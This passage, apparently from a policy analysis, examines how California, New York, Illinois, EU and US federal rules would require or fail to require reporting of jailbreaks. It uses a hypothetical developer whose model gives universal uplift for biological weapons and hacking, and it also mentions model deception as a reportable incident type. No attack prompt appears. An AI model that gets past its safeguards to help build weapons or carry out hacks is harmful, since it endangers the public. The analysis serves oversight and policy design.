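The second row is the most troubling. A stranger has instructions for a biological weapon, but Larkfield has no duty to file an incident report because nobody has been hurt. The incident rules would also let Larkfield decide whether to call the police, though it would have strong reasons to do so, including its own legal liability if an attack followed.

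The state laws are hard to interpret for the case in the third row. They count harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Three deaths are too few on a strict reading, but a broader reading counts any harm from the kind of event that could have killed more than 50 people. The broader reading fits better with the laws' stated aim of alerting authorities to emerging threats, and a sensible developer would report the incident without waiting for more deaths.

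The Code avoids this problem because its signatories agree to report even a single death if they reasonably suspect that the model was involved. They also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, rather than wait for victims to contact them.

The EU would also receive much more detail than the states. A state report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the event involved internal use of the model. Under the Code, Larkfield would have to update its first report at least every four weeks while the incident continued and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. That report must include a root cause analysis with the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office could therefore end up holding the working jailbreak prompt, which it would have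 to protect as carefully as Larkfield should.

The result changes if the jailbreak helps with hacking instead. Suppose a criminal uses Larkfield's model to carry out a serious hack of a hospital, causing $5 million in damage but no deaths. The state laws almost certainly don't require a report, but the Code would require Larkfield to file one within five days.

#### Should the law cover jailbreaks before they cause harm?

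*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, describes seven design choices. One is whether a system covers only actual harm or also risks that have not yet led to harm. The three states require reports only of actual harm for every type of incident except deception by the model. That exception is a useful precedent because lawmakers have already accepted that some failures of control are worth reporting before anyone gets hurt.

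A reporting rule could cover only universal jailbreaks that provide serious uplift and remain unfixed after, say, 14 days. Without these limits, officials could receive too many reports, most of them about narrow jailbreaks that don't deserve a regulator's attention. Reports could leave out the prompt so that the agency wouldn't become another store of working jailbreaks.

New York might be able to adopt such a rule without a new law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it gives the new office rulemaking authority, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A developer could challenge the rule by arguing that the legislature deliberately limited reports to critical safety incidents, and it is hard to predict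 who would win.

### Duties that reach jailbreaks indirectly

#### Published safety frameworks

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and check whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment. California and New York penalise a company that breaks its framework, and Illinois will require frameworks from 2028.

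A voluntary promise can become a legal duty if a developer puts it in its framework. If Larkfield committed in its framework to telling the government about every universal biology jailbreak within a week, breaking that commitment could cost it $1 million in California, even though the jailbreak is not a reportable incident. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks would also become legally binding if the company added it to its framework.

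Companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and they can remove a promise later if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. New York requires slightly more than the other two states, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

#### Risk assessments

Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card. The developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The summary might have to cover a serious jailbreak found before release, but one found a month later wouldn't trigger a new report. Larkfield could wait to report it until it releases its next major model, and might have fixed the problem by then.

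Developers may redact published documents to protect public safety or their own cybersecurity, so they don't have to reveal how an attack works. They must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could cover a jailbreak that lets an employee misuse an unreleased model. But a company that has not assessed that danger would have nothing to send about it.

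#### Misleading statements

All three laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This ban is probably the strongest indirect limit on secrecy. Once Larkfield's red team has confirmed the biology jailbreak, Larkfield would risk breaking these laws if it announced that its biology safeguards had withstood every attack.

The ban doesn't obviously prevent silence, since Larkfield could avoid making a false statement by publishing nothing about biology. The laws forbid *making* a misleading statement, so a court would have to decide whether that includes leaving a claim on the company's website that was true in January but misleading by March.

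An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Larkfield's spokesperson told a journalist that the company knew of no jailbreaks, unaware that Dana had seen one at the help desk. If that jailbreak had concerned biological weapons, the answer would still have been in good faith, but it might not have been reasonable for the company to give it without a proper record of its findings.

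#### Audits

The Illinois General Assembly went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year starting in 2028. New York dropped a similar requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. If Larkfield promised in its framework to fix serious jailbreaks within 30 days, the auditor could ask for its list of open jailbreaks to check whether it was keeping that promise. Without such a promise, Larkfield could argue that the auditor doesn't need the list. The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, risk summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor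 might examine it only where the framework covers incidents.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which is sensible for working jailbreaks but makes a long record harder to check. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

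The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders might first learn from these that the developer had broken its own rules on jailbreaks, though probably long after it happened.

### Federal arrangements

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Section 2(d) also established a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that several government agencies share. Anthropic has promised to take part.

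The clearinghouse may not accept reports of jailbreaks. A cybersecurity vulnerability ordinarily means a flaw in software, and Anthropic promised separately to notify "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks. If the clearinghouse handled jailbreaks too, Anthropic would presumably have named it as the recipient. The clearinghouse could still be useful after a jailbreak. For example, if someone used a jailbroken model to find a serious new flaw in banking software, officials could use the clearinghouse to deal with the flaw while the developer worked on the model.

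CNAS proposed in June that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce and grade the attacks, share the information across government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger. A patch might be enough for a jailbreak graded as minor, but for a more serious one, officials could seek broader changes to the safeguards, restrict the model to users with verified identities or cut off public access. They could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the developer couldn't repair the model quickly.

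A standing process could have given officials a technical assessment before they used export controls against Fable 5. But CNAS did not propose legally requiring developers to submit their own findings, so officials would still hear mainly about jailbreaks that outsiders had found or that a company had chosen to reveal. The proposal to "authorize" disclosure is also ambiguous. It could mean that officials decide when the government publishes, or that independent researchers need officials' permission to publish, which would be a far greater restriction.

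A federal system could eventually replace much of the state reporting. All three states allow their agencies to accept compliance with federal rules or guidance if the standards are at least substantially equivalent, and Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits. A federal process would add to what developers must report now if it covered unused jailbreaks, which the states' definition leaves out.

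### When an employee may report a jailbreak

An employee can have a legal right to report a jailbreak that the developer has no duty to report. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to show that the developer broke the law. A reasonable belief that the developer violated SB 53 is a separate ground for protection.

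Suppose Omar works on Larkfield's biology red team and learns that managers have decided to leave the universal jailbreak unfixed for six months. He probably qualifies, because his job is to assess the relevant risks, the model is sold to the public, and the jailbreak provides expert-level help with a weapon. He would have a much weaker case if the jailbreak were narrow, if Larkfield were already fixing it, or if it only helped hackers who directed every step themselves.

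Omar can tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over him, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. CAISI should count as a federal authority because it is part of the US Department of Commerce. Journalists, other developers and the UK's AISI are not on the list. If Omar posts the jailbreak on social media, this part of the law doesn't protect him, and he may also help attackers.

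SB 53 forbids developers such as Larkfield to make or enforce any contract, including an NDA, that prevents an employee from making a report the law protects, or to retaliate against an employee who makes one. Larkfield can still use the NDA to stop Omar from giving the same information to a newspaper. He would also be wise to withhold the prompt itself until officials have a secure way to receive it.

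Large developers must also give employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. The employee who files a report gets monthly updates, and officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except any whom the employee has accused. An internal report could be enough if middle managers had kept the jailbreak from the board.

If Larkfield fires Omar, he can sue in California. Once he shows that his report probably contributed to the decision, Larkfield has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The court can also award him attorney's fees.

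| Rules | Who has protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Only reports to listed recipients |
| Illinois | The same group | The act itself gives employees no right to sue |
| New York | No whistleblower section in the RAISE Act | Employees have to rely on other laws |
| EU Code | Anyone who learned of the risk through work for the signatory | Non-retaliation is only an example of good practice |

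Illinois gives whistleblowers the same basic protection as California and adds the state emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive their reports. But employees there would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act to sue. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the Illinois law exempts employees' reports made under "Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct this, but until someone does, an employee has reason to be careful about describing an open jailbreak in writing.

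The Code covers a wider group, which seems to include contractors. Its signs of a healthy company culture include not retaliating against people who give authorities truthful information about systemic risks. This is weaker than a direct ban on retaliation, because a signatory could try to show that it had a healthy culture in other ways. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An unreported jailbreak may not be a breach, so the directive may not protect someone who reveals one.

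The largest gap in whistleblower protection is for people who aren't covered employees. Dana, who answers customers' messages, probably isn't responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a developer that keeps quiet about an unused jailbreak usually isn't breaking the law. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether "employee" includes someone who has left the company.

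Contractors and bounty participants are in an even weaker position, since SB 53's protections are for employees. Omar could report a jailbreak to the Attorney General despite his NDA. Priya, the researcher who signed Larkfield's bounty agreement, might know as much about the jailbreak, but she would need an exception in her contract or protection under some other law to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to include an exception for reports to governments, which would remove this difference.
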